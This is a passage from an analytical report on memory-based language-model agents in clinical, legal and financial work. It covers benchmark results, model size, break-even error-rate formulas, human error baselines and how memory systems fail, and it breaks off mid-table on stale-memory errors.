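# Language-model agents in medical, legal and financial decisions: tolerable error rates and human review

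## What these agents do, and why many run on small models

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, e-mail or payment systems. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent interprets an instruction, selects an action, observes the outcome, updates its memory and repeats. To renew a prescription, for example, an agent has to look up the patient, read the last blood test, check the dose and fill in the form, whereas a chatbot asked about a drug's side effects only has to answer the question.

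Hospitals, law firms and finance departments are considering agents for tasks like the following. A clinic's agent renews prescriptions using the medication list in its memory and recent kidney results. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so when they fail, an ordinary dose can become an overdose. A law firm's agent tracks a case's deadlines and the client's earlier instructions, including those the client later changed. A company's agent prepares supplier payments by checking invoices against orders and the bank details in its memory.

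### What a memory system adds

A language model on its own retains nothing from one session to the next. Anything it needs to know about a patient has to be in the text it receives at that moment, and that text has a maximum length, the context window. A memory system is software that writes notes from past interactions, updates them, and retrieves some of them for the model to use later. It involves four operations:

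- Writing: the system extracts facts from a conversation or document and saves them as notes.
- Updating: when a fact changes, the system replaces the old note or marks it as out of date.
- Retrieving: when a question arrives, the system searches the store and picks the notes that look relevant.
- Answering: the model reads the question together with those notes and produces an answer or an action.

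*HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, separately scores writing notes, updating them and answering questions. The systems that answered best also had complete and well-updated notes.

The backbone model is the language model that a memory system uses to write notes, answer questions, or both. Different models can do the two jobs. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to write the notes and the larger GPT-5-mini to answer from them, so an accuracy figure for "the memory system" in their study measures the two models together.

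They built this system to compare it with putting the whole history into the context window every time. Their longest test used chat histories of about 101,600 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The memory system condensed each history into roughly 2,900 tokens of notes and retrieved 20 notes per question. It answered 49.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5-mini with the full history. Some of the questions were about details the notes had left out. On a test of stable personal traits and preferences, the gap was only about 7 points.

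The notes lower the running cost. Writing them cost about 4 cents per history, and each question after that cost about a tenth of a cent, against almost 3 cents for a question with the full history. With the discount providers give on text that a customer sends repeatedly, the memory system became cheaper after about ten questions. Saving less than 3 cents a question may justify a 33-point loss of accuracy for a shopping assistant, but that is a lot of accuracy to lose on a medication list for so small a saving.

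So anyone deploying such an agent should first check whether the whole record fits in the model's context window. It often does. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, gave models running offline the complete records of 183 breast-cancer screening and treatment patients, and the longest record was under 27,000 tokens. A lawsuit's case file or several years of supplier correspondence can be far longer. The full history helps only if the model can use it. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's test, GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 120 billion parameters, scored 48.2% with the full history in its context, no better than the memory system.

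### Why organisations run the model themselves

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. In this report, a small model has up to about 10 billion parameters and can run on an organisation's own hardware. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, uses the same size limit. But Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, count anything under roughly 30 billion as small, and their best model for reading dental notes had 14 billion.

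Organisations that use small models most often cite confidentiality as the reason. Chuang and colleagues ruled out sending their dental notes to an outside provider because the notes contain protected health information. In finance, *Rethinking Scale* (2026) describes institutions that cannot freely send sensitive data to a cloud service and cannot afford large private infrastructure, which leaves them with models under 10 billion parameters. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026) covers a week in which vendors released models that run on laptops or single chips. Some Canadian lawyers already run a model on their own computers with the internet off, according to National Magazine's *Why some lawyers are turning off the internet to use AI*. Its author tried this on a four-year-old laptop and found it promising but not yet a real solution, because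 the laptop could not run a model large enough to read scanned documents, which make up most of the prosecution's disclosure.

The confidentiality argument for running models locally is weaker than it looks. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running models locally, acknowledges that cloud providers sign contracts covering sensitive data, including the agreements American health law requires. Leben's *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession* argues that the professional rule on confidentiality for American lawyers requires reasonable efforts and has never required zero risk, so a cloud tool that doesn't train on client data and limits how long it keeps them is often permissible. Courts have been harsher on public tools. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal judge refused privilege for documents that a defendant had made with a public AI service. Morrison Foerster's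 *Privilege in the Age of AI* stresses that the service's terms defeated any expectation of confidentiality and that no lawyer had directed the work. Neither fact applies when a law firm uses a service under a proper contract.

Keeping data on the premises also does not require a small model. Hokkaido University Hospital's closed network rules out cloud services, but Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026) report in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* running Kimi K2.6, a model of about a trillion parameters, there on a single server with eight high-end graphics processors (GPUs). The model scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 Japanese medical licensing examination, and the platform has been on the hospital network since September 2026. The strongest commercial models cannot be downloaded, but in July 2026 *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) put the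 gap at five points on a general index of ability, with the best downloadable model at 51 and the best closed one at 56.

Organisations choose small models mostly because of the price of hardware. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model needs 17 to 25 gigabytes of memory even after heavy compression, while a consumer graphics card has 4 to 16. A rural clinic may have no graphics card.

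Small models also cost less to run, but how much that matters depends on volume. Cloud access to a frontier model can cost $50 per million output tokens (*HARISSA*), and Place (2026) reported in *How banks are looking to tame their growing AI bills* that some banks were balking at what AI companies now charge. The NVIDIA researchers estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. At low volume, though, the saving is small. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) prices 10,000 diagnostic cases a year at $72 on a self-hosted model and $110 to $128 through cloud services, a saving of at most $56, which does not pay for a graphics card. The saving matters more for an agent that calls its model dozens of times per case, all day.

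Speed is another reason to use small models. The hospital services in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) run on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters and have one or two seconds to begin a reply. *HARISSA* treats a wait of over a minute as prohibitive for a clinician between patients. In the Finnish hospital study, an 8-billion-parameter model never took longer than 2.7 seconds, a 70-billion-parameter model took up to 20 seconds, and a 70-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers took up to 153 seconds. Such reasoning makes small models more accurate too, so a tight time limit can leave them less accurate than they could be.

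### What a small model gives up

The best current case for small clinical models is MedPsy, which Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) at Tether AI Research trained on answers from a 235-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter version matches Google's MedGemma-27B on seven closed-ended medical tests and scores 15 points higher on the harder part of HealthBench, a set of realistic clinical scenarios. It runs on a laptop or phone in under 5 gigabytes of memory, and no model of its size available a year or two ago had as much medical knowledge.

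Besides medical knowledge, the clinic's agent needs to be able to find the right fact in one patient's record. Saukkoriipi and colleagues' results are more relevant to that task. They asked 1,664 questions with expert-written answers.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 50.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 72.6% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical version) | 4 billion | 74.5% |
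| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 95.3% |

Accuracy varies far more among the small models than between the best of them and the largest model, so a buyer can infer very little from knowing that a model has 4 billion parameters. Medical training hardly helped. The best small model was still wrong nearly twice as often as the 70-billion-parameter one (8.9% against 4.7%). The 30-billion-parameter model looks like the best value because in compressed form it kept 94.1% accuracy and needed about 20 gigabytes of GPU memory. An organisation that can afford one good workstation card may have little reason to restrict itself to 10 billion parameters.

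The gap widens when the task calls for judgement. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which tests agents in the role of a general practitioner, Claude Opus 4.7 made the right diagnosis in 70.0% of cases, compared with 47.1% for a 7-billion-parameter medical model. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested models on ordinary processors without a graphics card, and the best, with 3 billion parameters, got between 49% and 65% of clinical questions right. In finance, small models struggle with multi-step calculations. Even the strongest models in *GPAgentBench-2K* were overconfident, and the three largest open models did not consistently commit fewer safety failures than models less than a tenth their size.

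The NVIDIA researchers would reply that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, and that a small model can take those while a large one handles the rest. This is persuasive for part of the job, such as reading the amount and due date off an invoice. But judging whether an e-mail announcing a supplier's new bank details is genuine is a different sort of task, and errors there are the ones that lose money.

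### Stakes, and who takes the decision

A decision is high-stakes when the harm from a mistake can be severe, irreversible, or borne by someone who did not choose the tool. Wrongly renewing a prescription for a patient with failing kidneys can meet all three conditions. A missed filing deadline can permanently end a client's claim, and the client may never have heard of the agent. Supplier payments usually carry lower stakes because the company chose the tool and can often recover a duplicate payment from an honest supplier, though money sent to a fraudster's account is much harder to get back. Stakes also vary within each agent's work. The clinic's agent, for example, may renew both a skin cream and a heart drug.

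Much also depends on how far the agent goes before a person steps in.

| | Drafts for a person | Recommends | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Fills in the patient's details; the doctor chooses drug and dose | Proposes renewal at the same dose; the doctor approves or refuses | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy |
| Law firm | Collects the dates in the file; a lawyer works out the deadline | Proposes a deadline; a lawyer confirms it | Enters the deadline in the firm's calendar |
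| Company | Copies invoice data into a form; a clerk checks and completes it | Marks the invoice as ready to pay; a manager releases the money | Pays the supplier |

A person who works from a draft still has to make the decision, and so has some reason to open the record, while a person given a recommendation only has to agree. If the doctor approves every renewal without looking, the agent is in effect acting alone, whatever the doctor's legal duties. There is little research on agents that do act alone. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents and found treatment planning and prescription missing from about 59% of them. The agents were strongest at looking things up and giving advice.

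Language models make mistakes even when they only look things up. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 2.9% of the answers from their best model, which has 70 billion parameters. A clinic that asked it 200 such questions a day could expect about six of these errors daily. How often can a system be wrong before a clinic, a law firm or a finance department should refuse to give it a particular decision? And if a doctor checks the answers, how many of the six errors will the doctor catch?

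## Setting a tolerable error rate for a decision

Suppose a correct automated decision saves b compared with having a person make it, and a wrong one costs h. If an agent is wrong in a share e of its decisions, the average gain per decision is (1 − e) × b − e × h. The break-even error rate, at which this gain is zero, is e = b/(b + h). If a correct prescription renewal saves the clinic $10 of a doctor's time and a wrong one does $10,000 of harm, the break-even rate is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, because one wrong renewal cancels the savings from 1,000 correct ones.

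An agent that errs at exactly this rate provides no net benefit, so an organisation should aim for a lower one. At an error rate of 0.05%, the clinic would keep about half of the $10.

The cost h must be net of the work the agent saved. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the example of a wrong automatic action that costs as much as ten human reviews. The system should then act alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be right, so the tolerable error rate is 10%. The formula gives the same result: acting alone saves one review, so the net cost of a wrong action is nine reviews, and 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. Standard accuracy scores can lead to a much laxer rule. F1, for example, balances false alarms against misses regardless of what either costs. One model in the same paper acted on 97.2% of the items when the cut-off was chosen to maximise F1.

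### Severity and reversibility

Within one organisation b varies little from decision to decision, but h can vary a thousandfold. The amounts in this table are illustrative.

| Decision | Saving if right (b) | Cost if wrong (h) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a skin cream | $10 | $200 | 4.8% |
| Renew a heart drug that the kidneys clear | $10 | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| Pay $10,000 to a supplier's usual account | $5 | $550 | 0.9% |
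| Pay $10,000 to a newly changed account | $5 | $8,100 | 0.06% |
| Enter a filing deadline in the firm's calendar | $20 | $200,000 | 0.01% |

When the harm h is much larger than b, the tolerable error rate is close to b/h, so doubling the harm halves the rate. A single threshold for the clinic's agent would make little sense, because the agent has to be almost 50 times as reliable on the heart drug as on the skin cream.

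The more accurate of two agents can therefore be the worse one. An agent that is wrong in 2% of cases, at $20 per error, costs 40 cents per decision on average. One that is wrong in 0.1% of cases, at $10,000 per error, costs $10. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores the severity of failures separately from accuracy for this reason. Its example of a benign failure is a file in the wrong folder, which takes a few seconds to fix.

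Reversibility changes h. Say the company recovers a wrong payment in a share r of cases, at a cost u in staff time, and loses the full amount L otherwise. The average cost is r × u + (1 − r) × L. A duplicate $10,000 payment to an honest supplier might come back 95% of the time for $50 of work, which gives the $550 in the table. Most of that comes from the 5% of payments that never come back. If recovery rose to 99%, the cost would fall to about $150 and the threshold would rise to 3.2%. The company might recover one payment in five from a fraudster's account, at $500 each, which would leave the threshold hardly higher than if it recovered nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for automating software security, puts reversibility ahead of severity and three other properties because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

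Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. The organisation must have a full record of the earlier state, it must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. People often call actions reversible that don't meet these conditions. A refund usually only compensates, leaving some limited difference that the organisation accepts. Nobody can undo a disclosure. A wrong date in the law firm's own calendar is reversible until the real deadline passes. A renewal already at the pharmacy is not exactly reversible, because the pharmacist has to cooperate. Once the patient has taken the tablets, nothing restores the earlier state. So r depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the error.

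An organisation that has used a model as a chatbot can't assume that the same error rate is tolerable for an agent built on that model. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a sent message or a completed payment persists, and that the agent's later steps build on it.

### Three rival standards

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) give the clearest defence of the cost break-even standard in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. They put a dollar price on errors, delays and abstentions, and choose the system with the lowest total cost. Their "price of error" is the most the deploying organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. For medical diagnosis, they estimate it from American malpractice data: a payout of about $500,000, one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, two thirds of claims involving a real error, and an error in one diagnosis in 100. On these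 figures, one error in 1,500 leads to a claim and the price of error is $333, although elsewhere in the paper they put it at about $1,000.

If b is $10 and an error is priced at $333, the threshold is 2.9%. That is 29 times the clinic's 0.1% because the price leaves out the harm to the patient. The other 1,499 errors cost the doctor nothing in this calculation, however much they harm patients. The break-even formula is defensible only if h includes the harm to everyone.

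Their broader finding is more reliable. On difficult mathematics problems, a single large model often beat a small model that passed its uncertain cases to a large one, even when a mistake cost as little as ten cents. If a mistake costs $10,000, lowering the error rate by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 per decision, far more than a small model saves in running costs.

The human standard requires an agent to be no worse than the person who now does the work. Many clinicians want AI to meet this standard or a stricter one. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of German surgeons, nearly two thirds wanted AI for disease screening to match or beat an experienced specialist. They were stricter about AI that supports treatment decisions.

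The two standards differ only in whether the money saved by automation can justify additional errors. The break-even formula above assumes that the person who would otherwise decide makes no mistakes. If that person has an error rate of q, and an error does the same harm whoever makes it, automation breaks even at an error rate of q + b/(b + h). The human standard allows a rate of at most q.

Supporters of a ceiling hold that no saving can offset certain harms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) formalizes this view. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how widely the harm spreads, but it treats irreversible harm separately. Its main result is that neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to reverse them can substitute for denying the agent the power to take them.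 Review before an action prevents some irreversible harm, but only what the reviewer catches. New York's court system has imposed this type of ceiling on its own judges and staff. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports that the courts' policy declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, whatever their error rate.

A ceiling can also be a maximum number of errors. Unlike the break-even rate, the tolerable rate then depends on the volume of decisions. A clinic with 50,000 renewals a year and an error rate of 0.1% makes 50 errors a year. If it will accept at most one fatal error in 20 years, the fatal error rate can't exceed one in a million renewals, and a clinic twice the size needs half that rate.

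Doctors make fatal errors too. If an absolute ceiling ruled out an agent that would halve those errors because it still makes some, more patients would die. A ceiling makes most sense where the process used without the agent is safer.

### How often people get it wrong

Applying the human standard requires a measured human error rate. *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* reports the results of the 2012 Practice Study, the usual source for prescribing in British general practice. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* covers 44,726 items that hospital staff prescribed. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled studies from 1978 to 2008 of how often staff made errors when copying facts from medical records or typing them into a database.

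In law, Nyarko and Salinas's *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* had sixteen American professors answer 40 contract-law questions and judge anonymised answers from colleagues and language models. Finance has more routine data. ACES Quality Management's *Q4 2025 ACES Mortgage QC Industry Trends* tracks defects serious enough to make a mortgage uninsurable or unsaleable, and MBA NewsLink's *ACES* gives the average for the year. LoanLogics, a vendor reporting its own data, compares mortgage documents with the data on file. The US Social Security Administration's inspector general (SSA OIG) audited urgent and special-case payments in *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026).

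| Task | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing in general practice | Clinically important error in an item | 5% (1 in 20) |
| Prescribing in general practice | Serious error in an item | 0.18% (1 in 550) |
| Prescribing in hospital | Any prescribing error in an item | 7.5% |
| Copying facts from medical records | Wrong value in a field | 6.57% |
| Typing data once | Wrong value in a field | 0.29% |
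| Typing data twice and comparing | Wrong value in a field | 0.14% |
| Answering contract-law questions | Answer that a professor flagged as harmful | 12.06% |
| Making a mortgage loan (2025) | Loan uninsurable or unsaleable | 1.50% |
| Recording mortgage data (2024) | Data differ from the document | 5.0% |
| Critical Social Security payments (2023) | Payment not processed accurately | 38% |

An error rate depends as much on which errors are counted as on who makes them. In general practice, the rate for all clinically important errors is 27 times the rate for serious errors alone. An error that causes the clinic $10,000 of harm is serious, so the clinic's tolerable rate of 0.1% should be compared with British general practitioners' serious error rate of 0.18%, and is somewhat stricter.

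Human error rates also vary, so there is no single rate for an agent to match. Hospital consultants made errors in 6.3% of items, and doctors in the middle training grades in 8.8%. The rate was 9.3% in teaching hospitals and 5.3% in district general hospitals, so an agent with a 7% error rate would be an improvement in the former but not in the latter. Where people do badly, matching their error rate is too low a standard. At the Social Security Administration, an agent could get 30% of critical payments wrong and still meet the human standard.

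The evidence for legal work is thinner, and none of these figures measures missed deadlines. Vals AI's *VLAIR* gave 200 American legal research questions to practising lawyers and to four AI products. The lawyers scored 69% and the products between 74% and 78%. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the sources 40% and presentation 10%, so the lawyers' result doesn't mean they were wrong 31% of the time. Their shorter answers also lost credit for leaving out elements of the reference answer. They still did better than the products on four of the ten types of question. In Nyarko and Salinas's experiment, the professors flagged only 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, less than a third of the rate for their colleagues' answers. On short research questions, at least, matching human performance is no longer a demanding standard.

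### Why the choice is a value judgement

No measurement can settle which of these standards is right. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which measures of error to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and what threshold the system must meet. They argue that each choice involves a view about which harms matter, even when developers present it as technical.

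Their running example is an app that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One such app advertised 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well. Supplier fraud poses the same problem. If one invoice in 2,000 carries a fraudster's bank details, an agent that pays every invoice is wrong 0.05% of the time. It would meet an error threshold of 0.1% but lose the money in every fraud, and fraudsters would soon send more. The company therefore needs separate thresholds for the share of fraudulent invoices the agent pays and the share of honest ones it blocks.

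The clinic faces the same problem with wrongful renewals and wrongful refusals. Giving the two errors different weights does not easily solve it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of the health service presupposes that the two are comparable, which some ethicists deny.

The tolerable error rate depends on the system's role. If an app replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to perform better than the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough. If no human has performed the procedure before, there is no human performance to compare the system with. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but gives no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think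 no uniform figure could work, and ask providers to document their reasons for the threshold they choose.

People disagree about whether AI should face a stricter standard than humans. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff of a Danish radiology department would accept errors in 11.3% of human readings of knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, but in only 6.8% of AI readings. The poll was informal and included secretaries, and the answers varied widely. Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, also forgave radiologists more readily than machines. By contrast, patients with an eye disease who ranked options in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* cared mostly about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result, and little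 about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

A preference for human error is hard to justify if a machine's error would do the same harm. Two of the Swedish women gave a better reason to be stricter with machines, whose errors may be systematic. One radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while a fault in a system that reads everyone's scans could be catastrophic.

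### When one party saves and another is harmed

At the break-even rate, the clinic saves $10,000 over a thousand renewals and one patient suffers $10,000 of harm. The most serious objection to the cost standard is that it averages these to zero, even though the clinic gets all of the gain and the patient bears all of the loss.

Including the patient's harm in h makes the total correct, but the patient still bears that harm. If patients were fully compensated, the clinic would pay for its own errors. But on Zellinger and Thomson's figures, only one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, so a clinic can't rely on the courts to ensure that patients are compensated.

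If the savings reach patients, for instance as shorter waits, and everyone runs the same small risk, each patient may expect to come out ahead before anyone knows who will be harmed. This argument for tolerating some errors works only if the risk is spread evenly. Ten errors in 10,000 prescription renewals is an error rate of 0.1%, but if all ten fall on the 500 renewals for patients with failing kidneys, the rate for those patients is 2%. A clinic should therefore apply its threshold separately to each group that might do worse, a possibility that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also raise.

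Using the human error rate as the standard is a more direct answer to the objection. If the agent makes fewer serious errors than the doctor did for patients like this one, automation hasn't raised that patient's risk to save the clinic money. So when the harm falls on outsiders, a sensible limit is the lower of b/(b + h) and the human error rate, set separately for each group. For the heart drug, that limit is 0.1%. A company that risks only its own money can use the cost formula alone. The reply fails for deaths and permanent injuries, which money can't make good, so the case for a ceiling is strongest there.

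### From a decision to each remembered fact

The error threshold applies to the whole decision, so each fact the agent draws from memory to make it needs a lower error rate. To renew the heart drug safely, the agent may need five facts: the drug, the dose, the latest kidney result, the patient's allergies and the other medicines. If each is wrong with probability f and errors are independent, all five are right with probability (1 − f)⁵. For this to equal 99.9%, f must be 0.02%. In general, an error threshold t for a decision that needs k facts allows an error rate of about t/k per fact. At the same threshold, a decision that needs twenty facts allows 0.005% for each.

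This allocates the whole error budget to memory errors. The model can also misjudge a case when every fact is correct. If the clinic reserves half the budget for such misjudgments, the tolerable error rate for each fact is 0.01%. Demonstrating a rate this low takes thousands of test cases.

People also get far more than 0.02% of facts wrong. At Garza and colleagues' error rate for typing data twice, about 0.7% of decisions based on five facts would have at least one wrong, and at their rate for copying from medical records, 29% would. Yet serious prescribing errors occur in only one item in 550. These figures come from different tasks, but the gap suggests that most wrong facts don't lead to a seriously wrong decision. If only one in ten does, the tolerable error rate per fact rises to 0.2%. A clinic can estimate this share by changing one fact at a time in test cases and counting how often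 the decision becomes unsafe.

That correction doesn't help much with errors that already matter. In the Finnish hospital study, a 70-billion-parameter model made clinically significant errors at a rate of 2.9%, about 145 times the allowance of 0.02%.

Errors in memory often aren't independent. A system that retrieves another patient's notes gets all five facts wrong at once. For a given error rate per fact, this makes fewer decisions wrong, because the errors fall in the same cases. If the five facts were always wrong together, each could be wrong 0.1% of the time and the decision's error rate would also be 0.1%. If no two were ever wrong together, the decision's error rate would be the sum of the five rates, so each fact could be wrong only 0.02% of the time. An allowance of 0.02% per fact therefore keeps the decision's error rate within 0.1% however the errors are related.

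Correlated errors weaken cross-checks. If two records of a dose are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, both are wrong in only 0.01% of cases. But if the agent wrote both from the same misread letter, the second record can't reveal the error. Even separate people's errors are not fully independent. If two typists' errors were independent and every mismatch led to a correction, typing data twice would cut an error rate of 0.29% to below 0.001%, but the pooled rate for double entry is 0.14%. The 0.29% and 0.14% figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough.

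Correlated errors also occur in clusters. A wrong allergy note can cause an error in every prescription renewal for one patient for a year, and a faulty update can write the same mistake into 300 records overnight. The average error rate may still meet the threshold, but a company that could absorb ten losses of $10,000 over a year may not survive them in one afternoon, and a clinic can't recall 300 patients as easily as one. If one fault can affect many cases, the organisation needs to limit how many, as well as set a tolerable error rate.

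### The same error in a memo and in a brief

The tolerable rate also depends on how an output is used. Williams contrasts a fabricated citation in an exploratory research memo with one in a brief filed in court. Suppose a correct citation saves a lawyer $20 of searching. In the memo, the lawyer looks up each case before relying on it, so a false citation wastes $40 of time and the break-even error rate is 33%. In the brief, a false citation may bring sanctions and damage the client's case. If that loss is $20,000, the break-even rate is 0.1%. If each brief has twenty citations and the firm wants at most one brief in a thousand to contain a false one, the error rate per citation can be no higher than 0.005%.

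*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year despite sanctions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the outputs of NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, even with relevant briefs to work from, and calls such failure rates unacceptable in practice. The problems included incomplete answers as well as false citations, but if each did as much harm as a false citation in the memo, a 66% rate would be too high even for the memo.

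Williams, who works in the New York court system, examined its rules, policies and professional guidance on AI to establish what lawyers need to know before they rely on a tool. Williams concludes that they need three measurements for each task: how often the tool fails, how severe the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Existing studies of legal AI measure only how often a few products failed at one point in time, and their methods differ too much for the results to be compared. Yet the New York documents contain instructions for legal aid programmes to track their own error rates, and training courses teach lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. Williams argues that courts and bar associations have relied on procedures such as training, checklists and mandatory review in place of the missing measurements.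 In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a lawyer filed fabricated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

A less severe error can need a stricter threshold than a more severe one if it is harder to detect. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation in a database, but nothing in a brief points to a controlling case that the agent missed, so finding it means redoing the research. Suppose checks catch 95% of fabricated citations and 10% of missed cases. If undetected, a fabricated citation costs $20,000 and a missed case $5,000. Ignoring the cost of the checks, the average fabricated citation then costs $1,000 and the average missed case $4,500, so missed cases need the stricter threshold.

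Some legal work already uses an agreed error rate. In document review for litigation, software sorts a fixed set of documents, lawyers check a sample, and courts have accepted the resulting statistics for over a decade. Williams doubts that a rate is always the right standard for a single document such as a brief, because inventing a case in a filing is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents. That is a fair point about how a judge will see it, but a firm deciding whether to let an agent draft hundreds of briefs still needs a rate. Williams leaves the choice of threshold to the users, because they differ in how much risk they will accept.

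## How a memory system comes to give a wrong answer

A patient takes 250 micrograms a day of digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys clear. In March the patient's kidney function drops, and a hospital letter halves the dose to 125. In June the patient asks for a renewal, and the clinic's agent proposes 250. Its memory system could have failed at any of four steps:

- Writing: the system saved the date of the hospital stay from the letter, but not the new dose.
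- Updating: it saved the new dose but left the old one in the store as if it were still current.
- Retrieving: both doses were in the store, and the search returned only notes of the old one.
- Answering: the model received both doses and used the old one.

The doctor reviewing the renewal sees the right patient, the right drug and a dose the patient took for years, whichever step failed. A test that scores only final answers can't distinguish the four failures either, and each needs a different repair. For example, better note-taking won't fix a search that keeps returning the old dose.

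### Facts that never reach the store

*HaluMem* simulates 20 users who talk to an assistant over 10 to 20 years while their jobs, health and tastes change. The benchmark lists 14,948 facts that a memory system should take from these conversations, including 3,122 updates to earlier facts, and contains 3,467 questions. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the system stores correctly. Note accuracy is the share of the system's notes that are factual. For updates, the benchmark counts how many the system makes correctly and how many it misses.

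| Memory system | Recall | Note accuracy | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 (graph version) | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Zep | not available | not available | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
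| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |

Only MemOS stored more than 60% of the facts, and only MemOS missed fewer than half of the updates. No system answered 70% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers for every system, so the differences come from the notes. Several MemOS developers also built the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about MemOS's lead.

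An omission at the writing step causes omissions at later steps. A system can't replace a note it never made, so if it misses a fact in January, it will usually miss the update in March. Every system made wrong updates in under 2% of cases, but mostly because so few facts reached the update step.

An omission can lead to a blank or a wrong answer. Mem0 left 27.8% of the questions unanswered for lack of a note and gave a wrong or invented answer to another 19.2%. A blank is usually easy for a reviewer to notice, but some are misleading. If the system never stored a patient's penicillin allergy, the allergy field on the renewal form is empty, just as it would be for a patient with no allergies.

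Storing more information does not fully prevent wrong answers, because some of what a system stores may be false. In one test, a simulated assistant mentioned false details that the user never confirmed, and each memory system was scored on how many it ignored. MemOS ignored 45% and saved the rest as facts. Memobase ignored 81%, but it also ignored most of the true facts. In a clinic, an agent might suggest in one conversation that a rash could be an allergy, then find "allergic to penicillin" in its own notes a month later. The note would be specific and dated, and a reviewer would have to reread the original conversation to learn that nobody had confirmed the allergy.

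### Stale memory

A stale memory is a stored fact that was once true but has since been superseded. In *MedCache*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used real hospital records to measure how much damage stale facts do. Their benchmark, LEMMA-Bench, covers 91 patients from a public research database, each with at least eight hospital admissions. The average record spans 5.8 years and contains 2,125 laboratory results. Experts drafted 474 questions and answers. The researchers removed any that a model could guess without the record, and kept 188 multiple-choice questions after two rounds of expert checking. Of these, 82 require one fact, 46 require combining values from different dates, and 60 require the criteria of several medical specialties.

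Every system used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 35 billion parameters, to generate its answers. The researchers sorted the errors by whether the system used outdated evidence, missed the evidence it needed, or fabricated something.

| System | Correct answers | Errors from outdated evidence | Errors from missed evidence | Errors from fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 38.1% | 59.9% | 28.4% | 11.7% |
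| Plain document search | 48.9% | 53.6% | 44.0% | 2.5% |
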